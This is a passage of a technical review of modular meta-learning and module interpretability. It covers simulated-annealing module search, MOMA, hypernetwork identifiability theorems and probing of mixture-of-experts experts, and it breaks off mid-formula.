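Suppose there are three tasks, each the sum of two functions from the set $|x|$, $x^2$ and $\sin(4\pi x)$:

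- task A: $|x| + x^2$
- task B: $|x| + \sin(4\pi x)$
- task C: $x^2 + \sin(4\pi x)$

The algorithm receives only points from the three sums, not the separate functions. Task A currently uses $f_1 + f_2$, with an error of 0.30, and the search proposes $f_1 + f_3$, with an error of 0.35. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts this change with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. At 0.01, the probability is $e^{-5}$, less than 1%.

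Suppose the layouts settle at $f_1 + f_2$ for A, $f_1 + f_3$ for B and $f_2 + f_3$ for C. If A were the only task, $f_1$ and $f_2$ could divide the sum in any way. But $f_1$ is also used in task B, where any $x^2$ term in it would cause an error unless $f_3$ canceled it, and canceling it would cause an error in task C. Only one division fits all three tasks. Adding A and B and subtracting C gives $2f_1 = 2|x|$, so $f_1$ must be $|x|$.

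This argument assumes the right layouts. With three modules for three tasks, each module could instead learn half of one task's sum and appear twice in that task's layout. The error would be zero on every task, but no module would be reusable. Having many more tasks than modules rules this solution out.

### Why cooling makes the modules specialize

A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck early. In a simple example, each layout is a single module, each module outputs one fixed number, and four tasks have the correct answers 1, 2, 9 and 10. One module starts at 5 and the other at 30. The search assigns all four tasks to the first module because its output is closer to their answers. Training moves that module to the average, 5.5, and the second module never changes.

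At a high temperature, some tasks use the second module even though it is worse, so training moves it toward their answers too. Once the second module is near 9, tasks with high answers do better with it. As the temperature falls, the tasks stop switching modules, and the modules can settle at 1.5 and 9.5.

A module that appears in many layouts generally receives gradients from many roles and learns a compromise between them. Cooling reduces the number of roles until each module can adapt to the few it fits best. Alet and colleagues describe this as optimizing a smoother objective, the average error over the layouts the search visits at temperature $T$. This objective approaches $J(\Theta)$ as $T$ approaches zero. They cool too fast for the theoretical guarantee of simulated annealing to apply, so the search may still miss the best layouts.

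Unlike Shazeer and colleagues' sparse router, BounceGrad has no penalty for uneven module use and can leave modules idle. It relies on random choices early in training to give every module a chance of being used.

### Adapting the weights as well

Alet and colleagues compared modular meta-learning with MAML, a widely used method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). MAML trains the starting weights of a single network so that one or a few gradient steps on examples from a new task will make the network accurate on that task. During training, it takes such steps on each known task, measures the resulting error on other examples from that task, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error.

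MAML adapts by changing weights, and BounceGrad by changing the layout. MOMA (short for "modular MAML") does both. Before it scores a layout, it adjusts the weights on the task's training set:

$$\Theta' = \Theta - \eta\,\nabla_\Theta\, e(D^{\text{train}}, S, \Theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The search thus favors layouts that work well after a small adjustment. Once MOMA has chosen a layout for a new task, it takes a few more gradient steps.

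The fourth method in the comparison, a pooled network, trains on the data from all tasks together and does not adapt to new ones.

### Results on functions, pushing and human motion

The losses below are on a scale where always predicting the average output would score about 100. Lower is better.

| Task | Pooled | MAML | BounceGrad | MOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 98.1 | 26.5 | 32.5 | 19.8 |
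| Sums of two functions, 1–4 examples | 32.7 | 19.7 | 12.8 | 18.0 |
| Sums of two functions, 16 examples | 31.9 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pushing, known objects | 21.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| Pushing, new objects | 18.4 | 16.9 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Human motion, known actions | 35.7 | 35.5 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Human motion, new actions | 79.5 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

Alet and colleagues gave the pooled and MAML networks about ten times as many parameters as a single modular layout used (four times for human motion), to make up for the size of the library.

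The sums suit the method best, because the scheme adds two modules and every task is a sum of two functions. There were 16 functions and a library of 20 modules. With 16 examples, BounceGrad's loss was a twentieth of MAML's. It also recovered nearly all the functions, although none appeared alone in any task. Thirteen modules each matched one function, two matched $|x|$, and one matched both the cube root and a scaled arctangent, which have similar shapes. The other four were useless. The only poor match was for a function with a sharp peak near zero.

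This is a much better division of labor than most networks without assigned jobs have achieved. But the designers had supplied the correct scheme and roughly the right number of modules. In *Code for the papers Modular meta-learning and NRI with Fast Modular meta-learning*, they recommend a library 10–30% larger than the expected number of parts, and report that small changes to the library's size made little difference. Researchers have since studied the conditions for recovering the true modules as a separate topic.

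The sums are weaker evidence about new combinations. Alet and colleagues count 16² = 256 possible tasks and used 230 for training. But order doesn't change a sum, so the 256 ordered pairs contain only 136 different sums. If the split treated the two orders as separate tasks, as the count suggests, about 90% of the test sums of two different functions had already appeared in training.

The sine waves have the form $\sin(ax + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ can take any value. A fixed library can't have a module for every value, so adjusting the weights is important, and BounceGrad did worse than MAML. MOMA did better than both. With only 1–4 examples of a sum, however, MOMA did worse than BounceGrad, presumably because it overfit when adjusting the weights to so few points.

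The pushing data came from a real robot pushing 11 objects on 4 surfaces. The network had to predict how far an object would move and turn, given the object's position and orientation and the pusher's position and velocity. The scheme was a weighted average of several modules' predictions. Both modular methods beat MAML when the same object and surface had appeared in training, but their advantage disappeared with new objects. Reusable modules should help most with new objects, so either these modules did not capture properties that objects share, or a weighted average was a poor way to combine them.

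For human motion, the network received three successive poses of a skeleton and had to predict the next one. The scheme had separate modules for the torso, each arm and each leg, so the designers had assigned part of each module's job in advance. On new actions, MOMA had the lowest loss, but its loss of 73.8 was still close to the score for predicting the average.

In *Learning Quickly to Plan Quickly Using Modular Meta-Learning*, Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot that moves objects from one table to another. An existing planner decides the order of actions, and the modules propose details such as where to grip an object and where to put it down. They tried one version that adapts the weights, like MAML, and one that selects from a fixed set of modules, like BounceGrad. These methods did better than random sampling and hand-written rules.

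### What shared modules say about tasks

Alet and colleagues also argue that modularity helps explain what the system has learned, because a person can relate a new task to earlier ones that use the same modules. To show this, they calculated the percentage of modules that each pair of tasks shared.

In the pushing data, the triangles shared many modules with each other, as did the ellipses, while a butterfly-shaped object stood apart. The largest rectangle shared modules with the largest triangle, probably because they had similar sizes and proportions. The surface under the object made no clear difference, as Alet and colleagues expected for slow pushing. In the motion data, similar actions shared modules, but module sharing showed no pattern across the people performing them.

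These groupings are plausible, and the system had no labels for shape. But they show how tasks are related, not what any module computes. Two triangles may share a module because it handles corners, or because it happens to fit objects of that size.

The sums of functions allow a stricter check, because the true relations between them are known. Two sums with one function in common should share half their modules, and most did. Sums containing $|x|$ shared fewer, because two different modules had learned that function. Sums containing the cube root shared a module with sums containing the arctangent, a different function. Module sharing is therefore not a reliable sign of whether two tasks have a part in common. Both errors occurred in the experiment with the most accurate modules, which is a reason for caution about the groupings in the robot data.

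Alet and colleagues also suggest that engineers could verify each module once, using slow and laborious methods, and then validate new combinations with less work. They did not test this idea. How well it would work depends on the scheme for combining modules and on the property to verify. If every module's prediction stays between −1 and 1, any weighted average of the predictions does too, so engineers don't need to check that property again. In a chain, one module may output values outside the range in which engineers tested the next. Even if every module is safe by some standard, the search may still pick the wrong ones for the task.

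The proposal also conflicts with accuracy, because it requires fixed modules and only BounceGrad keeps its modules fixed. MOMA had or tied for the lowest loss in five of the seven comparisons, but it changes the modules' weights for every new task, so the modules in use would no longer be the ones engineers had verified. The modules MOMA learned for the sums had shapes similar to the true functions but different values, since they could still adjust later.

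### Modules arranged in a graph

The weighted average had not helped with new objects, so Alet, Bauza and colleagues (2018) tried a richer scheme, a graph neural network, in *Modular meta-learning in abstract graph networks for combinatorial generalization*. The network's nodes hold vectors of numbers and exchange messages along edges. Node modules update the vectors, and edge modules compute the messages.

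They modeled every object as a wheel, with one node at the center and several around the rim. A separate node for the pusher sends most of its signal to one part of the wheel, and five rounds of messages spread the effect to the rest. The library contains several kinds of node and edge module, and BounceGrad chooses one for each position. With eight nodes on the rim, for instance, it would have 9 node positions and 32 edge positions to fill. The nodes are "abstract" because nobody specifies which piece of the object each one stands for.

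The new data came from 250 objects that the researchers built by attaching four pieces to a central part, sometimes with added weights. After training on 200 of the objects, the network had 50 pushes of each remaining object to find a layout. A second test used objects of a different make, and a third used a plywood surface. The typical errors, in millimeters, were:

| Method | New objects | Objects of a different make | Plywood surface |
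|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled network | 8.1 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Weighted average of modules | 6.1 | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| Wheel of modules | 5.3 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| Attentive Neural Process (not modular) | 4.9 | 12.2 | 6.2 |

The wheel outperformed the weighted average every time, which suggests that the scheme had been part of the problem. The last row comes from *Omnipush* (2019), a paper about the same dataset, and shows that a non-modular meta-learner could do about as well. The evaluations differed, however. For example, the pooled network's error on new objects was 7.2 mm in *Omnipush* rather than 8.1 mm, so small differences between the last two rows mean little.

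Alet and colleagues also built a version that needs no search. It places a five-by-five grid over a picture of the object and chooses the module at each point by whether that point is empty space, plain material, a small weight or a large weight. Without using any pushes of a new object, it had an error of 4.7 mm. A person can read this layout because each type of module corresponds to a material. The wheel is harder to interpret because its module types have no names. Having the right layout in advance improved accuracy, as it did for the question-answering networks, but here it required knowing which properties of the object mattered.

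### Inferring how particles interact

In some physical systems, the choice of module has a meaning that researchers can check. *Neural Relational Inference with Fast Modular Meta-learning* (Alet, Weng and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) studies particles that influence one another's motion. In one dataset, springs connect some pairs of particles. In another, the particles have electric charges, so each pair either attracts or repels. The system has to infer these relations from the motion alone.

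Every scene is a separate task. All the particles use the same node module $g$, and the search assigns an edge module to each ordered pair of particles. The predicted state of particle $i$ one step later is

$$s_i^{t+1} = s_i^t + g\Big(s_i^t,\ \sum_{j} h_{S_{ji}}(s_j^t, s_i^t)\Big)$$

where $h_{S_{ji}}$ is the module for the influence of particle $j$ on particle $i$. If the modules specialize, one should compute attraction and another repulsion, and the layout then lists the relation for every pair.

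The original search method, simulated annealing, was too slow for this. Five particles have 20 ordered pairs, so two types of edge module give $2^{20}$ possible layouts, more than a million. In slides on the work, Alet, Weng and colleagues note that most of the proposals from simulated annealing were bad.

They therefore trained another network, the proposal function, to suggest better changes. Given the particles' paths, it assigns each pair of particles a probability for every edge module. For each proposal, the algorithm picks one particle at random and draws new modules for all the influences on it together, since these tend to depend on each other.

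The proposal function trains on the search's current layouts because the true relations, which would be ideal training data, are not provided. These layouts are poor at first, but as the search finds better ones, the proposals improve, which speeds up the search. The search still accepts or rejects every proposal based on its error, so the proposal function's mistakes mostly just slow the search.

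The other improvement was to process many scenes at once. This is easy because all the scenes share module weights, whereas MAML has to adjust the weights separately for each task. The two changes made the method about a hundred times faster and allowed training on 50,000 scenes instead of a few hundred.

Alet and colleagues compared their modular method with a 2018 method by Kipf and colleagues that decides on each relation independently. Both identified 99.9% of the spring connections correctly. For charged particles, the modular method got 88.4% of the relations right and the earlier one 82.1%, while a network trained on the true relations got 95.0%. Deciding independently is a handicap with charges because the relations depend on one another. If A attracts B and B attracts C, then A and C have the same charge and must repel each other. The modular method can use this dependence because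 it searches over whole layouts and tests how well all the relations together predict the motion. It also needed a third to a fifth as much training data to reach the same accuracy.

These scores are stronger evidence for interpretability than the shared modules in the robot data, because they compare each choice of module with a known fact. The layout usually matched the true relations, even though training rewarded only predicting motion. In the paper's published reviews from the NeurIPS 2019 conference, one reviewer objected that all the data were synthetic and came from systems designed for this type of model. The objection is fair, since real interactions may not fall into a small number of types.

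Fixed modules also made it possible to perform a task that was not part of training. Alet and colleagues hid one of five particles connected by springs, then searched for a starting position and velocity for it that would explain the motion of the other four. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus in a similar way. The estimated path of the hidden particle was more accurate than the ten-step predictions that some simpler methods made with all five particles visible. However, the model used in this test had been trained with the true connections, so it did not have to infer the connections and the hidden particle at the same time.

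Even with the proposal function, the search does not learn which layouts are common across tasks. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (Bakermans, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2018 method as the closest in spirit to its own, but replaces simulated annealing with probabilistic inference. A gating network learns which modules tend to follow which, so the system can focus on likely sequences for a new task. The designer still has to choose the number of modules in advance.

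## Later meta-learned modules, and when they match the true ones

Alet and colleagues could check the modules they learned from sums of functions because they had chosen the functions themselves. For the robot data, they had no known functions to compare the modules against. People can interpret a module as a part of the problem only if it matches one of the parts that generated the tasks, so it would help to know when training produces such a match.

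### Learning which layers need to change

Chen, Friesen and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Meta-Learning with Shrinkage*, asked the more modest question of which parts of an ordinary network need to change from one task to the next. Their modules are the network's existing layers, kept in their usual order. The method adapts to a task by changing the weights of a few layers, whereas BounceGrad rearranges modules whose weights are fixed.

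Each layer $m$ has shared weights $\phi_m$, and each task $t$ has its own version of them, $\theta_{t,m}$. The model treats the task's version as a random draw from a normal distribution centered on the shared weights:

$$\theta_{t,m} \sim \mathcal{N}(\phi_m,\ \sigma_m^2 I)$$

The variance $\sigma_m^2$ is a single learned number for each layer. Taking the negative logarithm turns the distribution into a penalty, so adapting to a task means minimizing

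$$\text{loss on the task's examples} + \sum_m \frac{\lVert \theta_{t,m} - \phi_m \rVert^2}{2\sigma_m^2}$$

Moving one weight by 0.1 adds 0.005 to this total if the variance is 1, but 50 if the variance is 0.0001. A layer with a tiny variance therefore keeps its shared weights in every task.

Fitting the variances and the weights to the same examples would fail. If every task uses the shared weights, the probability density grows without limit as the variances shrink to zero, so the fit would keep every layer fixed. Chen and colleagues instead adapt the weights on some of a task's examples and adjust the variances to reduce the error on others. With infinite variances, the penalty disappears and one version of the method becomes MAML.

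The first test of the method used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, where each task was to tell apart 20 characters from one alphabet. The output layer ended up with a much larger variance than the other eight layers, and adapting it alone worked about as well as adapting all the layers. With plenty of data, learned variances raised accuracy from 77.8% to 78.9% in one comparison and from 72.8% to 73.6% in another, but both gains were within the margin of error. The gains were larger when each character had only a few examples.

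The second test was to imitate a new speaker's voice from a few minutes of recordings, using a speech network with 123 layers. Chen and colleagues adapted the 12 layers with the largest variances, which adds 16% of the network's parameters for each new voice. People rated how natural the speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What changes for a new voice | 4 minutes of speech | 8 minutes of speech |
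|---|---|---|
| A short vector describing the speaker | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| All layers, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| All layers, meta-learned starting weights | 1.93 | 2.09 |
| 12 layers chosen by variance | 1.98 | 2.28 |

The same network scored 2.59 after training on 40 hours of speech. All the ratings are low partly because the network was a reduced version of the standard one. The last row's lead is clear with eight minutes of speech but within the margin of error with four.

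The 12 layers sit in the middle of the network and respond to stretches of sound lasting 43–85 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier layers handle the fine detail of the sound wave and later ones handle rhythm and intonation, and that neither needs to differ much between speakers because the network receives the pitch and linguistic features as inputs. Adapting only the 12 layers reproduced voices about as closely as adapting every layer, so these 12 can evidently capture the differences between speakers.

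In other problems, different layers needed to change. Adapting the second-to-last layer worked best in standard image tests, and adapting the first worked best for sine waves. A designer who always treated the output layer as the task-specific part would often be wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that a large variance may not always mean a layer is sensitive to the task, especially when layers differ greatly in size. The variances also show where in the network tasks differ, but they don't identify the parts that make up a task.

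### A teacher with known modules

In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) compared learned modules with true ones by using a teacher network to generate tasks for a student network. The teacher has its own modules, and the student has to learn from examples of inputs and outputs.

Both are hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network. Here a module $\Theta^{(m)}$ is a complete set of first-layer weights, and each task has a code $z$ that sets how much of each module to add:

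$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}, \qquad y = a^{T}\psi(W(z)\,x)$$

The function $\psi$ could be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All tasks share the output weights $a$. With the code (0.6, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0), the teacher adds 0.6 times the first module to 0.7 times the second and leaves out the other four. Because the teacher mixes the modules before applying $\psi$, the result can differ from the sum of what the two modules would compute separately.

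The student never receives $z$. For each task, it fits its own code to the examples, and it adjusts its modules over many tasks.

### Which combinations the student needs

Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also fit every other combination of the teacher's modules, under these main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
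- The training combinations are connected, meaning that a chain of combinations, each sharing a module with the next, links any two of them.
- The student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Every module appears, but a student can still fail on a task that combines 1 with 6, because modules 1–3 never occur together with modules 4–6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 fixes this. The student can then handle all 63 possible selections of modules after learning as few as 15 tasks, three for each of the five pairs. The number of tasks needed grows only linearly with the number of modules, although the theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task.

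Connections matter because hidden neurons have no natural order. Suppose module A makes neuron 1 read input $p$ and neuron 2 read input $q$, while module B makes neuron 1 read $r$ and neuron 2 read $s$. With output weights of 1, the teacher computes:

- A alone: $\psi(p) + \psi(q)$
- B alone: $\psi(r) + \psi(s)$
- A and B together: $\psi(p + r) + \psi(q + s)$

A student that learns B with the two neurons swapped still gets every B task right, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. But when it combines A and B, it computes $\psi(p + s) + \psi(q + r)$. If $p = 1$, $r = -1$ and the other inputs are 0, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 1. No choice of code corrects this for all inputs, but training on tasks that combine A and B would have exposed the error.

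The condition on size rules out a different failure. In one of Schug and colleagues' counterexamples, the teacher has a single hidden neuron and three modules with weights $A$, $B$ and $C$. Training covers $A$ with $B$ and $B$ with $C$, so the combinations are connected. The student has three neurons:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | $A$ | $B$ | 0 | 1 |
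| Neuron 2 | 0 | $B$ | $C$ | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | $B$ | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 1 gives the right answer when a task combines $A$ and $B$, and neuron 2 does when a task combines $B$ and $C$. In each case, the other two neurons cancel each other out. The student has in effect stored the two combinations separately, and it fails when a task combines $A$ and $C$ because no single neuron has the weights for both.

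### Breaking the conditions

In experiments, the student's modules aligned closely with the teacher's when the training combinations were connected, and noticeably less when they were not. A student somewhat larger than the teacher learned better, because one of exactly the teacher's size is hard to train. Alignment declined once the student had more than eight times as many hidden neurons as the teacher or more than twice as many modules, but only if tasks switched modules fully on or off. When tasks mixed modules in varying amounts, extra size did not reduce alignment.

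Schug and colleagues then made the problem harder by letting the teacher's modules affect several layers and giving the student limited data. They compared hypernetworks with MAML and with ANIL, a related method that adapts only the output layer. Only the hypernetworks handled held-out combinations of modules well. But when one module never appeared in training, they did worse than MAML and ANIL on the tasks that needed it.

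The hypernetworks also failed when each training task used only one module, even though every module appeared in training. Such tasks give a network no evidence about how the modules fit together. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found something similar in language models, where the "modules" are recurring steps in written reasoning rather than parts of a network. If reinforcement learning had left out one kind of step, training on problems that combined it with other steps repaired the gap, but training on that step alone did not.

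A more recent hypernetwork had comparable trouble with combinations. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) train one to produce all the weights of a tiny network from three examples of a puzzle, such as flipping a row of colored cells. Each tiny network is a weighted mix of the same learned sets of weights, much as in the teacher-student experiments. The hypernetwork gave similar transformations similar weights, but it only partly succeeded at new compositions of transformations. This may be partly because each training episode came from just one of 14 basic transformations. The theorem does not strictly apply, though, because performing one transformation after another is different from adding their weights.

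The theorem covers tasks that combine any number of modules, but Schug and colleagues' student networks did worse when a task combined more modules than any training task had. Extra steps to find the task's code helped only somewhat.

They also tested simulated agents in grid worlds, where the tasks did not come from a hypernetwork. In one, an agent collected colored objects according to a hidden mix of up to three of eight sets of preferences. The hypernetworks again did better than MAML and ANIL on new combinations, and their errors rose when the preferences occurred in separate clusters during training, even with about the same number of combinations.

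The theorem's main limitation is still that it describes a student that has already reached zero loss. Training may never reach that point, and Boopathy and colleagues added a step before training to address this. Schug and colleagues also found that the amount of data needed grew unfavorably as they added modules.

### What "up to a linear transformation" means for names

Even a perfect student recovers the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation, which means that each true module is a weighted mix of the student's modules. Suppose the teacher has one module for pushing boxes and another for jumping over them, and the student learns these two:

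$$S_1 = \text{push} + \text{jump}, \qquad S_2 = \text{push} - \text{jump}$$

The student can produce pushing as $\tfrac{1}{2}S_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}S_2$ and jumping as $\tfrac{1}{2}S_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}S_2$, so it can solve every task that the teacher can. More data would not change its modules, since the loss is already zero. But neither module is "push" or "jump". Someone who checked when $S_1$ is used would find it in both kinds of task. Even the standard test of removing $S_1$ from a pushing task would give a confusing result, because it would leave half of the pushing weights minus half of the jumping weights.

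The mixing is the same for every task, so someone who knows the true codes of a few varied tasks can work it out and then translate the student's code for any other task. Schug and colleagues did this by fitting a linear decoder on some tasks, and they tested it on held-out combinations. It predicted the true codes almost perfectly when the training combinations were complete and connected. Its predictions were worse when one module was missing from training, and worse still when the combinations were disconnected. The decoder also worked for hypernetworks that combine modules nonlinearly, which the theory gives no reason to expect.

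For most real problems, nobody knows the true codes of any tasks, but an additional assumption could help, such as that each task uses few modules. In the example above, pushing needs two of the student's modules but would need only one if the modules were "push" and "jump", so a penalty on using many modules would favor the modules that people can name. Schug and colleagues cite a proof by Lachapelle and colleagues that such a penalty can separate the individual parts in a simpler, linear setting, but they leave open whether their own modules are interpretable.

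Some designs avoid mixing altogether. Qian and colleagues built networks with a separate channel for each input, and the modules typically matched the true functions up to scaling. The modules had to be deep enough, because when they were shallow, the shared layers after them computed part of those functions. Kong and colleagues have a theorem under which the steps in written reasoning can be recovered up to relabeling, so a person would have the right steps and only need to name them.

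### Modules that take turns

In the system that Bakermans and colleagues proposed in 2025, only one module is active at a time, so modules do not mix. Each module is a small recurrent network. At every step, a gating network, also recurrent, gives each module a probability based on the current input and on which modules have run so far. The system samples one module from these probabilities, and that module produces the output. The modules learn the operations, and the gating network learns the order in which they tend to occur.

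The main test uses lists of six numbers. At each step, the correct output is the previous output with its entries shifted around by some number of places, plus a random input:

$$y_t = S_s(y_{t-1}) + x_t$$

A shift by two places turns $(a, b, c, d, e, f)$ into $(e, f, a, b, c, d)$. Each task uses three shifts in a row. Shifts of 0 or 1 last three steps, shifts of 2 or 3 last four, and shifts of 4 or 5 last five. For example, one task might use the shifts 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2. The system receives no label for the task and no signal when the shift changes.

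The system solves a new task without changing any weights, by searching for the sequence of modules that best explains the outputs. Six modules and 12 steps allow more than two billion sequences. But if the gating network has learned how long each shift lasts, only three choices of module remain, which allow at most 216 sequences.

The search uses a particle filter, a standard statistical method that keeps many guesses at once. Each guess is the sequence of modules chosen so far. At every step, the system extends each guess with a module drawn from the gating network, then scores the extended guess by the probability it gives to the observed output. The system draws the next set of guesses in proportion to these scores, so if two guesses score 0.09 and 0.01, the first will fill about nine-tenths of the places. Training adjusts the modules and the gating network together to increase the average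 score.

When Bakermans and colleagues gave each trained module simple test lists, the module shifted them exactly as one of the six true operations would. In five training runs, the modules' correlation with the true operations rose to 1 and stayed there, as did the correlation for the gating network's probabilities. The match was one-to-one, although the order of the modules was arbitrary. This is a much better basis for naming the modules than a match up to a linear transformation. The modules probably matched so closely because each has to produce the output for its step almost alone. A module that blended two shifts would cause an error whenever it ran, and no other module could cancel the unwanted shift.

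The system could solve a new task from a single example sequence, even when it received the correct output at only a few of the steps and the task was four times as long as any in training. Without the gating network, it could still solve new tasks with feedback at every step, but not with sparse feedback. An ordinary recurrent network learned the training tasks if it received a label for each task, but did poorly on new ones.

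A second test replaced the shifts with six short curved movements, which the system had to join into longer paths. The learned movements closely matched the true ones.

Both tests suited the system unusually well. It had six modules for six operations, and the tasks came from the kind of process it assumes, in which one operation follows another. Bakermans and colleagues also had to start from very small weights to keep training from getting stuck. They call the results a proof of principle and suggest that a future version could add a module whenever the existing ones fail to explain a new task.

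### Meta-learning without imposed modules

An ordinary network might also learn reusable parts if it practices on enough related tasks. Lake and Baroni argued something close to this after training a standard transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examined networks trained this way. In each language, a network sees 14 example phrases translated into sequences of colors, then has to translate new phrases. The transformer got 95.2% of the new phrases right, and an LSTM with an added memory got 87.8%.

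Most of this test required little new structure, since 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training. Willkomm and colleagues therefore varied the structure. On new pairings of familiar left and right sides of a rule, the transformer was 95% accurate and the LSTM 89%. When a rule had a property that never occurred in training, such as a new position for the function word, accuracy was often between 13% and 45%, even though the examples demonstrated the rule just as often. Accuracy was also lower on longer phrases, even at lengths within the trained range. Both networks got more than 98% of two-word phrases right, but on eight-word phrases the transformer got 64.5% right and the LSTM only 10.5%.

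The most direct test of composition used two familiar rules, $f$, which reverses the order of its two arguments, and $g$, which keeps it. The examples demonstrated both rules and how they combine in pairs. The transformer then had to translate phrases that used three rules in alternation:

| | $f$, $g$, $f$ | $g$, $f$, $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts of the phrase right when asked separately | 98.8% | 100% |
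| Whole phrase right | 0% | 2.6% |

The transformer perfectly translated phrases that used $f$ three times, so length was not the problem. Most of its translations for $f$, $g$, $f$ were what three uses of $f$ would have produced.

Bakermans and colleagues' system, by contrast, could join familiar operations into much longer tasks than it had trained on. This doesn't show that modules would solve the transformer's problem, because the tasks were very different and Willkomm and colleagues did not train a modular network on their languages. They also tested only the networks' outputs, and note that stronger evidence would require recovering the rules from a network's internal computations. The transformer may have separate parts for $f$ and $g$ and still be unable to chain them correctly.

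## Whether the experts in large language models can be interpreted

Researchers built most of the networks described so far to study how modules divide a problem, but the makers of large language models use modules mainly to save computation. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In every layer, one step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that feed-forward network with a sparse layer of experts. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and each layer uses eight of them per token, so only about one billion of the model's seven billion parameters are active at a time. Researchers call models without experts dense.

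Training does not reward an expert for doing something a person could name, so these models are a large-scale test of whether imposed structure makes the parts interpretable as a side effect. Several groups published results in 2026, which seem at first to contradict one another.

### More features than dimensions

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which makes it hard to understand a model one neuron at a time. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

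Suppose a network has two neurons and three features to store. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1. Reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When the first two features occur together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If the features are rare, they occur together even more rarely, so the network can store the third feature with little error. But each neuron then takes part in more than one feature, which makes it harder to interpret.

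Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether experts reduce superposition. Their toy networks compress 100 independent features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstruct them. The dense network has all 20 dimensions in one block, while the mixtures divide them equally among four, ten or 20 experts. They measured the number of features per dimension, where anything above 1 means superposition. This number was highest in the dense network and fell toward 1 as the number of experts grew. Features in different experts never share a dimension, so they cannot interfere with each other.

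However, superposition helped the dense network reconstruct the input more accurately than every mixture at every level of feature rarity, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew. When Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert more monosemantic, they mean that it has less superposition. But a network can keep two features fully separate and still spread each over two neurons, as in the earlier example of neurons that carry $x + y$ and $x - y$. The toy result therefore doesn't show that single neurons become readable.

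It doesn't show that every expert becomes a specialist either. In networks of ten experts with ordinary starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. An expert that did represent a feature cleanly handled about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs in which that feature was the only one present.

### Finding a concept in one neuron

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for a similar effect in 12 real language models, six mixtures and six dense. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), 20 elements of computer code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token consists of digits.

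Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept. For the digits concept, they would collect tokens that are digits and tokens that are not, and compare each neuron's average activity on the two groups. Three neurons might give these results:

| Neuron | Average on digits | Average on other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
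| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The method keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trains a simple classifier, the probe, on their activity alone. With $k = 1$ the probe uses only neuron A, and with $k = 2$ it uses A and B. If one neuron is a good digit detector, the probe does nearly as well with $k = 1$ as with $k = 64$. If dozens of neurons each carry a little of the information, the probe does poorly at $k = 1$ and improves as $k$ grows.

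Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer of every model, and on every expert in the mixtures. For each concept they reported the best layer, which in a mixture means the layer with the best expert. In the mixtures, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score. The dense models scored lower at every $k$, with the largest gap at $k = 1$. The mixtures scored higher on almost every concept, in all four categories.

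A mixture has more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of computation, so its neurons might be cleaner only because it has more neurons. To check this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active for each token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher. The mixtures' scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

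They conclude that sparse routing is the main cause. The trend is suggestive, but the models also differ in other ways, such as expert width. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and a Qwen3 expert has 768, which makes it hard to separate the effects of sparse routing and narrow experts.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Herbst and colleagues probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it, because they wanted to measure how the expert itself represents a concept. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. A neuron in a dense model has to distinguish the concept across all the text, without this filtering, so the probes compare a router and neuron together with a neuron alone.

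Filtering can also distort the scores. The probes are scored by F1, and a probe that answers "yes" every time has an F1 of

$$\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

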